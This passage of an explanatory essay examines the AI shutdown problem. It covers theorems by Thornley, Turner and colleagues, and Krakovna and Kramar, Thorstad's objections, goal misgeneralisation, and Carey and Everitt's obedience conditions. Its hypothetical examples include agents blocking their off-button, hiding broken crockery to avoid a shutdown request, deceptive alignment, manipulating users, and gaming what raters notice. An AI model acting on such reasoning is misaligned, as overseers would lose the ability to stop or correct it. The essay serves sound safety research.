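Costs slightly widen the range of cases in which the system has no reason to interfere with the button. Preventing a press raises the chance of a full shift by 80 percentage points, so it is worth a cost of 1 only if the full shift is worth over 1.25 more than the short one. If pressing the button also cost 1, pressing would be worth 59 in the last column, no better than leaving the button alone.

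Thornley's theorem is more general than this example, because the agent doesn't have to attach numbers to outcomes or maximise an average. It has to satisfy six conditions:

1. Its preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead. It predicts what would follow each action, with and without a press, and judges the action by those predictions.
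3. It does not mind whether it has tried to interfere with the button. If two trajectories are otherwise identical, it is indifferent between them.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind having more chance of one and correspondingly less of the other.
5. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
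6. It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome without a press reliably chooses Prevent, and an agent that prefers the outcome with a press reliably chooses Press. The proof works like the sum above. The third and fourth conditions make all outcomes with a press equally good, whichever action came before, and likewise all outcomes without one. The three actions therefore differ only in their odds of a press. The second condition makes the agent judge the actions by those odds, and the sixth makes it choose the action with the best odds of the outcome it prefers. Thornley uses the other two conditions to link the separate comparisons.

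An agent that never interferes with its shutdown button must break at least one of the conditions, so Thornley treats them as places to look for a solution. Most are unpromising. An agent that cannot think one step ahead would be useless, and an agent that doesn't want better chances of what it prefers would hardly be acting sensibly. The third condition looks like the weakest, because designers could try to train an agent to dislike interfering with the button. Philosophers have disputed several of the other conditions as rules of rational choice, but Thorstad does not challenge those and objects to the third.

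### Why a tie is fragile

The first theorem is a problem only if useful agents often have a preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem shows why this is likely for agents with complete preferences. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two prospects, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Suppose such an agent is indifferent between a short trajectory X and a long trajectory Y. If it prefers a slightly improved version of X, X+, to the original, transitivity implies that it also prefers X+ to Y. Any improvement or worsening, however small, breaks the tie. If the mug robot's designers set their bonus at exactly 45, the two shifts are both worth 50. But if a meeting leaves one more mug to wash in the afternoon, the full shift is worth 51. If somebody goes home early, it is worth 49. When interfering carries no penalty, the robot blocks the button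 in the first case and presses it in the second.

Ties are also rare, as Thornley shows with an agent whose job is to discover facts. To be useful, the agent should generally prefer finding more facts to fewer in the same amount of time. Suppose it can find between 0 and 5 facts in either a short trajectory or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. Each short trajectory can be tied with at most one long trajectory, because the agent strictly ranks the long ones among themselves. So at most 6 of the 36 pairs can be ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30. An agent that cared less about how many facts it found would have more ties but would be worse at its job.

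Real agents will not have such tidy preferences, and Thornley calls the example "unduly precise", but the general point still holds. An agent that makes many distinctions between trajectories of the same length will also make many between trajectories of different lengths, as long as its preferences are complete and meet the other conditions. Thornley therefore went on to look for a remedy in incomplete preferences.

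The theorem does not show whether the agent prefers shorter or longer trajectories. In principle, the agent could prefer every short trajectory to every long one. Explaining why an agent would usually prefer to stay on requires something like Omohundro's argument, which depends on what the agent wants.

### What a patient agent will pay

Making interference take more time or effort might keep the button safe. The first theorem doesn't account for that time or effort, but a robot that spends an hour guarding its button loses an hour of washing. If it only weakly prefers to stay on, guarding the button may not be worth the lost hour.

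Thornley's third theorem suggests that this hope conflicts with usefulness. An agent is patient if it will accept less now for the sake of more later. Suppose an agent can achieve its goal to degree $i$ at one step and $j$ at the next, and that it has this much patience:

- it would give up $e$ now to gain $ke$ later, so it prefers $\langle i-e,\ j+ke\rangle$ to $\langle i,\ j\rangle$;
- it would not take an extra $e$ now if that meant losing $le$ later, so it prefers $\langle i,\ j\rangle$ to $\langle i+e,\ j-le\rangle$.

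An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of $\langle i,\ j\rangle$ and $\langle i,\ \text{shutdown}\rangle$, in which it shuts down before the second step, or is indifferent between them. If it prefers to keep running, or is indifferent, then it also prefers $\langle i-e,\ j+ke\rangle$ to $\langle i,\ \text{shutdown}\rangle$, so it will give up $e$ at the first step to keep running. If it prefers shutdown, or is indifferent, then it prefers $\langle i,\ \text{shutdown}\rangle$ to $\langle i+e,\ j-le\rangle$, so it will give up $e$ to be shut down. The more patient the agent is, the larger the sacrifice can be for the same later gain or loss.

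In Thornley's example, the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which requires little patience. It is also indifferent between shutting down after the first step and running for one more step without finding anything. The agent would therefore give up all 50 facts at the first step if doing so prevented a shutdown and let it find 101 at the second. It could use the resources it would have needed to find those 50 facts to protect itself instead.

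An impatient agent would give up less to interfere with its shutdown button, but it would also be bad at any task that requires preparation. In practice, shutdown depends on whether people can keep the sacrifice needed to interfere larger than a usefully patient agent would accept. The theorem doesn't rule this out. An agent might have to break through a well-guarded system to reach its button, and the 101 facts might not be worth the effort. But the margin shrinks as agents become more patient, and it would shrink further if they found easier ways to interfere.

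### How many goals favour staying on?

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove that most goals favour staying on. Thorstad describes their model in detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). An agent moves between a finite number of states, and each state has a reward. Later rewards count for less, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each step. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself.

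Imagine a mug robot in a corridor. It can switch itself off or enter a part of the building with three rooms, where it can move around freely or stay in any room. Suppose its only goal is to maximise its average reward over a very long time, so its best strategy is to find the state with the highest reward and stay there. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the three rooms and the off state in 24 ways. The off state gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the robot does best to stay on. With nine rooms, being off would be best in only one assignment out of ten.

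In Turner and colleagues' theorems, "most" refers to the ways of reshuffling rewards among the states, starting from any reward function or any set of beliefs about what the rewards might be. If one action leads to a region containing a copy of the region another action leads to, and the agent can reach these regions only through those actions, then at least as many reshufflings favour the first action as the second, for every value of $\gamma$ below 1. An agent that is off can only stay off, so almost any other region contains a copy of the shutdown region.

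They also prove that states with more options carry more power, which they define as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward an agent could collect starting from state $s$ if the reward function were $R$. The formula subtracts the reward of $s$ itself because power concerns what the agent can do next. It then averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals, including good ones.

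The theorems are about optimal behaviour under reshuffled rewards. They don't describe how a system acquires its goals or give the probability that training produces a goal that favours staying on. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that agents which look far ahead would gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

Thorstad shows how much the argument depends on counting states by replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the rooms outside, and by the same theorem, most reshufflings favour going there. It would then be easy to make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, it is presumably because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states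 about equally, however many there were. But then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, and this applies to the original argument too.

Thorstad makes the same point about people. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. The number of bad options doesn't make a decent person likely to choose one, because the person's values came from upbringing and experience, not from reshuffling. This is a fair criticism of reading the theorems as a forecast. The theorems do establish that, in environments like these, an agent doesn't need an unusual goal to avoid shutdown. For an agent to accept shutdown, its rewards must have a particular structure, which training has to supply. Krakovna and Kramar later adapted the approach to goals that fit an agent's training, which makes it more relevant to real systems.

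*Instrumental Convergence?*, by Gallow, uses decision theory to test whether a wide range of goals share the same means, including when an agent's basic desires are chosen at random. Gallow published an article on the subject, *Instrumental Divergence*, in 2025. According to Thorstad's summary, Gallow finds some tendency for agents to keep their options open, but few of the other proposed shared means. On this view, nobody can show that agents will seek power in a troubling sense without saying more about what those agents want. Disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

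This is less reassuring about shutdown than about a takeover, since an agent that is off has no options. But Gallow also distinguishes between preserving options and making it as likely as possible that they remain. An agent might pick a room with three doors over a room with one and still do nothing to keep people from locking the doors. Thornley's first theorem seems to close this gap, since an agent that prefers the outcome in which the shutdown button isn't pressed will try to make a press less likely. But the theorem assumes that interfering with the button changes nothing else the agent cares about, and an agent with randomly chosen desires might happen to dislike something about guarding a button.

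### Several goals

In his two papers, Thorstad also objects to the informal argument. Bostrom argues that because survival would help an agent achieve its goal, the agent is likely to pursue survival. But an agent may have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the rule of law. An AI system might likewise care about people's wishes as well as its task, and those wishes might count against staying on even when the task counted in favour. To infer that a system will resist shutdown because survival is useful to it, one has to say which goals it has and how much weight each carries.

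Thorstad adds that the catastrophes that worry people most would make many goals much harder to achieve. For example, a robot whose only goal was to wash dirty mugs would need people to drink from them, although a robot whose goal was to keep desks clear would not need people.

This objection applies less to Thornley's theorems than to Bostrom's thesis, because the theorems don't assume a single goal. They start from the agent's preferences over whole trajectories, which already reflect all its goals. If caring about people's wishes makes the agent prefer to leave the button alone, the third condition of the first theorem fails. If it makes the agent prefer to be shut down, the theorem implies that the agent will try to cause a shutdown.

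The weights are still a problem. Suppose the mug robot loses 40 points whenever it blocks its button, because it cares about what people want. Blocking was better by only 35 in the original example, so the robot now leaves the button alone. Then it moves to a much larger building, where a full shift is worth 500. Leaving the button alone is now worth 54.5 and blocking it is worth 449.5 before the deduction, a difference of 395, so losing 40 points no longer stops the robot. Thornley worries that any trained dislike of interfering with the button may hold throughout training and then give way when the agent discovers an opportunity to achieve far more than it could before.

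### A request is also information

Thorstad's other objection is that Thornley's first theorem covers only unconditional preferences, not what an agent prefers once someone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, who picked something up on a walk and, on the whole, preferred to eat it. When Thorstad told him to drop it, the dog did, because his preference was different given that someone had asked. Thorstad adds an earlier step to Thornley's situation, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down.

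A request can change the agent's choice in two ways. One is by changing what it expects. People who ask for a shutdown may have seen something that the agent has missed, so the request is evidence that carrying on would end badly. Suppose the mug robot counts a serious accident as −1,000, and had never considered that its work might cause one. Someone then asks it to stop. If $p$ is the chance of an accident that it now expects from a full shift, that shift is worth

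$$50(1-p)-1000p=50-1050p.$$

The short shift is still worth 5, so the robot prefers to shut down once $p$ exceeds about 4.3%. This preference requires no special attitude to the button, and the third condition of Thornley's theorem still holds. Thorstad expects many agents to seek shutdown in such cases. Doing so would break Thornley's rule against causing a press, but Thorstad's version of the problem allows it.

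The other way is through the agent's attitude to disobedience. An agent that respects people's wishes may not care about interfering with a button nobody has mentioned, but it may well care about ignoring a direct request. If it does, then after a request it prefers some trajectories to others because of what it did about the button, so the third condition fails.

Both points weaken the claim that an agent with an ordinary goal will resist shutdown whatever people say to it. But the first works only if the agent already counts the accident as a loss. A robot that values nothing but clear desks can believe everything people tell it about the danger and still value a full shift at 50. The agent also has to trust people's judgement. If it thinks they often panic over nothing, a request might raise $p$ to only 2%, which isn't enough.

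Another gap is that Thorstad asks what the agent does after a request, but an agent could act earlier, for example by hiding the broken crockery that would have led someone to make one. Thorstad's second requirement forbids preventing requests, so this matters for his version of the problem as well as Thornley's. An agent that cared about people's wishes might reason the same way about a request it only expected, and leave the crockery where people could see it. But if the agent cared mostly about its task, hiding the crockery would be an easy way to keep working.

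Thorstad replies that anyone who expects disaster has to defend the strong assumption that future agents will be so confused about people's wishes, or so indifferent to them, that they would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Pointing out that perfect alignment is hard is not enough. Thorstad's dog does not always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". Thornley's case for a shutdown button rests on a weaker claim, that nobody can yet be confident how far a trained system's respect for people's wishes extends or how strong it is. Thorstad wants evidence before accepting that such agents are likely, which is compatible with Thornley's wish for a safeguard that works whether or not they are. How much the two disagree in practice depends on what goals systems learn in training.

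## Does learning the wrong goal make a system more likely to avoid shutdown?

A system can learn the wrong goal and still accept shutdown, and it can resist shutdown while pursuing the goal its designers intended. The mug robot could have either fault, both or neither:

| | Accepts shutdown | Resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal: wash dirty mugs | Washes dirty mugs and stops when told | Washes dirty mugs, but blocks its button so that it can wash more |
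| Unintended goal: clear desks | Takes clean and full mugs too, until someone turns it off | Takes clean and full mugs too, and blocks its button so that nobody can stop it |

Learning the wrong goal is not enough to make a system resist shutdown. A robot that clears desks, for example, will resist only if it predicts that being shut down would leave mugs on desks and it can prevent the shutdown. The CoinRun agents pursued the wrong goal, but their levels had no off-switch, so the experiment did not test whether they would resist shutdown.

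Some wrong goals favour shutdown. Suppose each practice session in the mock offices ended as soon as the last dirty mug was in the dishwasher. The robot could then have learned the goal of ending sessions quickly, because it earned the same points as washing dirty mugs quickly. In an office with a shutdown button, that robot would press it straight away. Even a robot with the intended goal may resist shutdown, because it can't wash the afternoon's mugs while it is off.

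Having the wrong goal and resisting shutdown are much worse together than apart. A robot that resists shutdown but has the intended goal is a nuisance when someone needs to repair it, but it still does the job people gave it. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, expect a system that accepts shutdown to do limited damage even if it seeks power in other ways, because people would turn it off once they noticed. They add that such a system would not deceive people in order to stay on. This relies on people noticing in time, which is easier when a robot fails to bring coffee than when a system makes a subtle error in a company's accounts. If a system with the wrong goal also resists shutdown successfully, people cannot stop it even after they notice the problem.

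### Why researchers discuss the two together

People have a reason to shut down a robot that has learned the wrong goal. They might want to turn off a well-behaved robot too, for maintenance or during a fire drill, but they have to stop one that is pouring away fresh coffee before they can fix it.

A wrong goal can also remove a system's reasons to accept shutdown. Thorstad gives two reasons for a system to comply with a shutdown request: the request serves as a warning, and the system respects people's wishes. Both depend on the system having a goal that includes what people want. A robot that values only clear desks has neither reason, so it may be less willing to stop than a robot with the right goal, even though people have more need to stop it.

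A system may learn the wrong goal for its task and still learn to respect shutdown requests. Ngo and colleagues consider systems that learn several goals, some intended and some not, and say that with luck the intended ones would prevent serious misbehaviour. They doubt that this would hold for a very capable system. Suppose such a system has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its notion of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide enough search for ways to make money will probably find some that are honest by its standard but not by ours. A learned respect for shutdown requests could fail in the same way.

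Designers also may not discover a wrong goal until the system is already in use, so they need to be able to stop it then.

Ngo and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, in which a future system has a wrong long-term goal and can tell that it is in training. Earning high reward would make people more likely to trust and deploy the system, and would make the training algorithm less likely to change the system's goals. The system would therefore behave well as long as that served its goal, and would presumably accept shutdown too, until it detected that training was over. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

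AI Alignment Awards ran separate contests on the two problems, but the organisers did not claim that either problem causes the other. One contest was about how to prevent or detect goal misgeneralisation, and the other was about how to make sure that powerful AI systems are open to being shut down. The contests offered prizes of up to $100,000 and had a final deadline in May 2023. The organisers chose these topics because they considered them "two of the most important problems that make AI alignment difficult", and they hoped to draw new people into the field. In a discussion of the announcement, they added that neither problem was yet defined well enough for precise grading criteria.

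The judges also kept the topics separate. According to the list of winners, the contests received 118 entries, of which three on goal misgeneralisation and four on shutdown won final prizes. Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000, for an early version of his work on the shutdown problem.

But the two problems overlap in one of the contest organisers' examples of possible goal misgeneralisation, in which designers train an agent to care only about the next ten steps but it learns to plan over a longer period. This agent might have a reason to guard its shutdown button against a press an hour from now, which an agent with the intended goal would not have, even though the two would have looked the same in training. The misgeneralised goal would then be the cause of the agent's resistance to shutdown.

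Two of the winners also connected the problems. Paul de Font-Reaulx, who won a prize for work on goal misgeneralisation, considered a highly capable system that has to predict what people want in situations they have never told it about. He argued that the familiar cases of instrumental convergence, such as avoiding shutdown, are failures to predict this correctly.

Elliot Nelson, a winner in the shutdown contest, proposed that after shutting a system down, people correct its beliefs and put it back to work. A system unsure of its true objective would have a reason to accept shutdown if it expected the correction to help. If it was certain of its objective, the only benefit it could expect would be improved abilities. Nelson named misgeneralisation as one way the proposal could fail, because the system might stop trusting the correction process in new situations.

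### Counting the goals that fit the training

These arguments explain how a wrong goal could lead to shutdown resistance, but not how often it would. Turner and colleagues' theorems counted reshufflings of rewards, whether or not the resulting goals fit a system's training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) narrows the count to goals that fit the training.

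They assume that the agent learns a goal and, for simplicity, treat it as a reward function $\theta$ that assigns a number to every state. This need not be the reward function that the designers used. They then divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. Write $\pi(s)$ for the action that the trained agent takes in state $s$, and $Q_\theta(s,a)$ for the reward it can expect under $\theta$ if it takes action $a$ there. The training-compatible goal set is

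$$G_T=\{\theta : Q_\theta(s,\pi(s))\ge Q_\theta(s,a)\ \text{for every action } a \text{ and every visited state } s\}.$$

The set contains every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. For CoinRun, it includes goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level.

The rewards that $\theta$ assigns to unvisited states made no difference to what the agent earned in training. Swapping those rewards around therefore turns one training-compatible goal into another. (Strictly, this also requires that no action available in training could have taken the agent to the new states. Otherwise a large reward there might have made a different action better.)

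Now suppose that the mug robot starts work in the lobby of a building unlike any of its mock offices. It can shut down or enter one of three rooms, and it can stay in any room for as long as it likes. Its goal assigns a reward of 1 to one of these four options and 0 to the rest. Shutdown ends the run, so the robot would collect a reward for it only once, but it collects a room's reward at every step it spends there. If each step of delay takes a tenth off the value of a reward, staying in the room with the 1 is worth

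$$1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10.$$

| Where the goal places the 1 | Value of shutting down | Value of the best room | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0 | 10 | Goes to room A |
| Room B | 0 | 10 | Goes to room B |
| Room C | 0 | 10 | Goes to room C |
| Shutdown | 1 | 0 | Shuts down |

All four goals fit the training equally well. One favours shutdown and three favour avoiding it, so if the robot is equally likely to have learned each, it has a three in four chance of avoiding shutdown.

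The general proof works by swapping rewards. Let $r_{\text{off}}$ be the reward that a goal assigns to shutdown and $r_{\text{room}}$ the reward it assigns to some room. Let $V$ be the number of visits that the robot could expect to make to that room, with later visits counting for less. In the example $V$ is 10. If the goal favours shutdown, $r_{\text{off}}$ must be at least $V$ times $r_{\text{room}}$, and when $V$ is above 1, this makes it the larger of the two. After a swap, the room is worth $V$ times $r_{\text{off}}$ and shutdown is worth only $r_{\text{room}}$. Since

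$$V\,r_{\text{off}}>r_{\text{off}}>r_{\text{room}},$$

the new goal avoids shutdown.

If there are $n$ such rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has $n$ swapped versions that avoid it. No two goals share a swapped version, because it is always possible to tell which swap produced it from where the largest reward now is. At least $n$ compatible goals therefore avoid shutdown for each one that favours it, which makes their share at least

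$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

A "room" can be any state that the agent can reach from its new situation and is able to keep returning to.

The true share may be higher than this bound. Suppose the robot's goal assigns a reward of 1 to one option, 0.5 to another and 0 to the other two. There are 12 ways to arrange these rewards, and the robot avoids shutdown in all of them. Even when shutdown has the reward of 1, the robot avoids it because the room with the reward of 0.5 is worth 5 in total.

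### What the theorem assumes

Krakovna and Kramar state their assumptions openly and ask for research on how likely they are to hold:

1. The agent learns a goal during training.
2. Training picks that goal at random from the training-compatible set, with every goal equally likely.
3. The numbers of possible states and actions are finite.
4. No state has a negative reward.
5. The agent gives enough weight to later rewards.
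6. The agent cannot get from its new situation to any state that it visited in training.

The ban on negative rewards matters because if every room gave the robot a negative reward and shutdown gave it zero, it would shut down at once. Gunter and colleagues describe an earlier design like this, in which the agent tries to shut down immediately. Penalties are also common in ordinary training. In Brown and Young's mazes, for example, the agent received a penalty of 0.1 for every step that did not reach the target.

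The conclusion can also fail for an impatient agent. Suppose each step of delay halves a reward's value, and the robot would reach the only room two steps later than it could have shut down. $V$ is then 0.5. If shutdown has a reward of 1 and the room has 0.8, the robot prefers shutdown by 1 to 0.4. If the two rewards are swapped, it still prefers shutdown, by 0.8 to 0.5.

The assumption that old and new states are completely separate is harder to accept. Krakovna and Kramar say that CoinRun meets this condition, because the agent never saw a level with the coin somewhere else. But a real office building has desks, corridors and dirty mugs like those the robot saw in training, and that training limits the value its goal can assign to familiar states. This overlap wouldn't necessarily make shutdown more likely. If the robot could walk from the lobby to a familiar office full of dirty mugs,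 its training would have given it a reason to stay on.

The theorem also counts shutdown among the new states, so it doesn't cover a robot whose designers often turned it off during training and rewarded it for accepting shutdown. Those rewards would limit the value its goal could assign to being off. Thorstad notes that Krakovna and Kramar don't argue that situations like the one in their theorem are common or that they risk catastrophe.

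### Are all compatible goals equally likely?

Thorstad mainly objects to the assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely. This extends his point that having many bad options doesn't make a decent person likely to choose one. You have probably never found someone's pet albino snake unattended, but if you did, you wouldn't steal it, because you have learned from other situations how to treat animals and other people's property.

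If all compatible goals were equally likely, experience of this kind would not help an artificial agent. An agent that had learned to leave garden snakes alone would be as likely to have a goal that favoured stealing the albino snake as one that favoured walking away, and each additional way to misuse the snake would make walking away less likely. Thorstad considers this implausible for today's leading systems, which learn to recognise features that situations share, such as theft. A system that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar settings may therefore honour them in new ones, especially if a request is urgent and comes with good reasons.

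The known cases of goal misgeneralisation support Thorstad on this point. The CoinRun agents kept running in the same direction when the coin was elsewhere because the new levels looked like the old ones. If training had not affected how they behaved in those levels, there would have been no reason to expect this. Brown and Young likewise found that their agents' choices between new objects followed the features of the objects they had trained on. Treating every compatible goal as equally likely is therefore a poor model of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system carries over the wrong lesson from similar situations.

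But learning from similar situations doesn't guarantee that a system will accept shutdown. The robot that clears desks in one new office after another also learns from similar situations. So the objection undermines the figure of three in four but doesn't show that the true figure is low.

Thorstad is more optimistic because he expects broader training to make misgeneralisation rarer and less extreme. He points out that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests. He also asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

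A model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of what it would do with real power. Ngo and colleagues also argue that a model can understand what designers want without adopting it as a goal. The training algorithm selects for high reward and for whatever its biases favour, such as simplicity, and neither guarantees a desirable goal. They agree that wider training removes many misleading correlations, but expect some to remain. For example, so many tasks require resources that training might consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. Training could similarly reinforce a goal of staying on, because an agent can usually earn rewards only while it is running.

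### What remains if the odds are unequal

The three-room example can show how much depends on the odds. Suppose training makes the goal that favours shutdown $k$ times as likely as each of the $n$ goals that avoid it. The chance that the robot shuts down is then

$$\frac{k}{k+n}.$$

With three rooms, the chance is one in four if the odds are equal and 90% if $k$ is 27. With 99 rooms, the same $k$ gives only about 21%, and reaching 90% would require a $k$ of 891.

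Whether a larger building makes a robot more likely to avoid shutdown depends on what the robot has learned. If training has left it with a separate, arbitrary attitude to each room, more rooms mean more ways to have a goal that avoids shutdown. But if it has learned a general lesson about shutdown requests, the number of rooms is irrelevant. Dividing one room into ten would not change the lesson, so $k$ would rise along with $n$ and the chance of shutdown would stay the same. Thorstad's snake example assumes a learner that generalises like this, and counting goals gives no useful estimate for such a learner.

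Unequal odds could also make shutdown less likely. Ngo and colleagues suggest that goals with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent, so training might produce "follow instructions" more readily than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". By the same reasoning, "clear desks" might be easier to learn than "clear desks until someone says stop". If $k$ were 0.1 in the three-room building, the chance of shutdown would be about 3%.

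Whatever the odds, if nothing in training bore on shutdown, a system's perfect training record can't show whether its goal favours accepting or avoiding shutdown in a new situation. Any confidence has to come from knowing something about how the system generalises. Thorstad takes seriously the related worry that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks. He says that adding more of both is a sensible proposal, but that the theorem gives it no support.

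The theorem also doesn't compare wrong goals with the right one. Suppose the designers wanted the robot to work in room A. A robot with that goal would avoid shutdown, and so would a robot with two of the three unintended goals. If the unintended goals are equally likely, learning a wrong goal would lower the chance of avoiding shutdown from certainty to two in three. Now suppose the designers wanted the robot to turn itself off in any building it didn't recognise. A robot with that goal would accept shutdown, while a robot with any of the three unintended goals would avoid it.

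Whether learning the wrong goal makes a system more likely to resist shutdown depends largely on whether the intended goal included accepting shutdown. If designers only intended a task, such as washing dirty mugs, a robot that learns a different task may be no more likely to resist than one that learns the right one. If they also intended the robot to stop when people ask, a robot that fails to learn this part of the goal has one less reason to stop, and its other goals may then give it reason to stay on.

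Testing this requires systems that acquired their wrong goals in training. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a method for turning any trajectory of an AI agent into a shutdown test, but it covers only goals that the agent receives in its instructions. The paper suggests that agents with misaligned goals from training may resist shutdown more, but leaves this to future work. It proposes running the tests on models deliberately trained to be misaligned and on models told to pursue goals of their own choosing. Only the models trained to be misaligned would show the effect of a goal learned in training, and researchers would need to compare them with models that have the intended goal and the same skills.

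## Would a willingness to shut down learned in training hold in new situations?

Suppose the mug robot's designers train it to accept shutdown. During practice in the mock offices, someone occasionally says "Please shut down". The robot earns five points if it stops and loses five if it carries on. After a few thousand of these orders, it stops every time. But several rules other than accepting shutdown would have earned the same points, so this lesson can misgeneralise as the one about mugs did.

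| What never varied in training | What the robot may have learned | An order that would show the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Orders came late in the shift | Stop when the task is nearly done | An order at nine in the morning, with mugs on every desk |
| Orders had the same wording | Stop on hearing "Please shut down" | "Turn yourself off, now!" |
| The person giving the order was in the room | Stop when someone is watching | An order by radio from another building |
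| Someone soon switched the robot back on | Stop if work can resume later | An order to shut down for good |
| The robot could interfere only by standing in front of the button | Don't stand in front of the button | A press that the robot could prevent by locking a door |

The first rule is especially easy to mistake for obedience. A robot that has almost finished its work loses very little by stopping, so it was never trained to shut down with a lot of work left. The robot could also have learned to value staying on for its own sake, as the agents in the keys-and-chests game learned to value keys.

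A robot can ignore an order to shut down without having learned the wrong goal. For example, it may keep working because it can't make out the words "Turn yourself off, now!", which is capability misgeneralisation.

Designers can rule out the substitute goals they think of by varying the shutdown orders used in training, much as moving the coin helped in CoinRun. But they still have to notice which features stayed the same throughout training. A high rate of compliance in tests of a current language model doesn't settle whether it would comply in new situations, because those tests also use particular orders in particular settings.

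### Obeying every order or only the usual ones

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give definitions that separate these cases. In their model, an AI system acts, a person decides whether to request a shutdown, and the system decides how to respond. Write $H=0$ for a request to shut down and $S=0$ for a shutdown that includes any other agents the system has created. A system is obedient if

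$$P(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1.$$

The "do" means that someone makes the request regardless of whether they would normally have made it. A weaker condition, obedience on distribution, requires only that the system never ignores a request that people actually make:

$$P(S\neq 0,\ H=0)=0.$$

A robot that obeys shutdown orders only when its task is nearly done meets the weaker condition as long as people give those orders only late in the shift. It fails the stronger condition because someone could give the order early in the shift.

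Obedience is one of three conditions for what Carey and Everitt call shutdown instructability. The system must also ensure that the person is vigilant, meaning that they request shutdown whenever they should expect, given what they know, that letting the system run would be worse than stopping it. Finally, the system must be cautious, so that shutting it down does no harm on average. Without this condition, a robot could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, for example by taking over a building's fire alarms.

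Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions does people no harm on average. A vigilant person asks for a shutdown whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping, an obedient system stops when asked, and caution ensures that stopping is acceptable. Carey and Everitt note that even occasional disobedience in circumstances that never normally arise would break the link between their conditions and human control. No finite set of practice orders can confirm that a system would obey in all such circumstances.

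Observing that a system shuts down at the right times isn't enough either. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It has worked out what the user really wants, so it still shuts down when it should, and a tester who recorded only that would find nothing wrong. But if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's behaviour is worth −1 to the user on average, when shutting down would have been worth 0.

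### Is resisting shutdown too complicated a concept?

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) expects developers to try training systems to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown, and fears that this training may fail. One reason is that what counts as resistance depends on what people prefer. For example, avoiding an early shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not.

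The mug robot could make a press of its shutdown button less likely by washing mugs so well that nobody wants to stop it. It could also falsely claim that the dishwasher will flood if the robot stops. Designers can't define resistance as anything that makes a press less likely, since that would forbid good work. They could list the forbidden methods instead, but the robot might become averse only to those methods and later discover another.

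Thornley gives four ways the training could go wrong. Designers might reward the wrong behaviour, especially manipulation, because people tend not to notice it when it works. The system might learn the wrong lesson from correct rewards. Designers can't yet check which lesson it learned. And the system might start working against them partway through training. Thornley considers the complexity of the concept a large factor in all four, because simpler conditions are easier to train.

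One reply is that language models already grasp such concepts because they learn from human writing. Most can explain the difference between persuading someone and deceiving them, for example. Training would then only have to make the model averse to resistance, a concept it already has, and this might take little training however hard the concept is to define.

If a model already understands what resisting shutdown means, the concept is not too complicated for it to learn, but training may still not give it the right aversion. The model probably also understands "what the raters would call resistance" and "what the raters would notice". An aversion to any of these earns the same reward if raters catch every case, but if they miss some, a model averse only to what they would notice can earn more. Ngo and colleagues argued more generally that a model can understand what its designers want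 without adopting it as a goal.

Thornley's argument is more convincing about manipulation than about plain disobedience, and Carey and Everitt's conditions help to show why. Their definitions of vigilance and caution both include what is truly good for the person, so a system needs some grasp of human values to meet them. Obedience doesn't depend on values in this way, but it does require understanding what shutting down means, which is harder than it sounds for a system that runs an electricity network or has handed its work to other agents. Even so, training a system not to ignore a shutdown order looks much easier than training it not to improperly influence whether it receives one.

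### What a robot learns from being interrupted

Stopping a system during training can also make it less willing to be stopped. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry in boxes from outside for a reward of 1. Carrying is the more important job, so the rewards are correct. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone has to shut it down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to get outside, carrying a box is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting one, and the robot learns to stay inside and sort. Orseau and Armstrong worry that a robot could similarly learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

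Their solution starts by treating an interruption as a change in the robot's behaviour rather than an event in its environment. When someone presses the button, the robot temporarily follows another policy, such as standing still, as if it had chosen to. Whether this prevents the bias depends on the learning algorithm.

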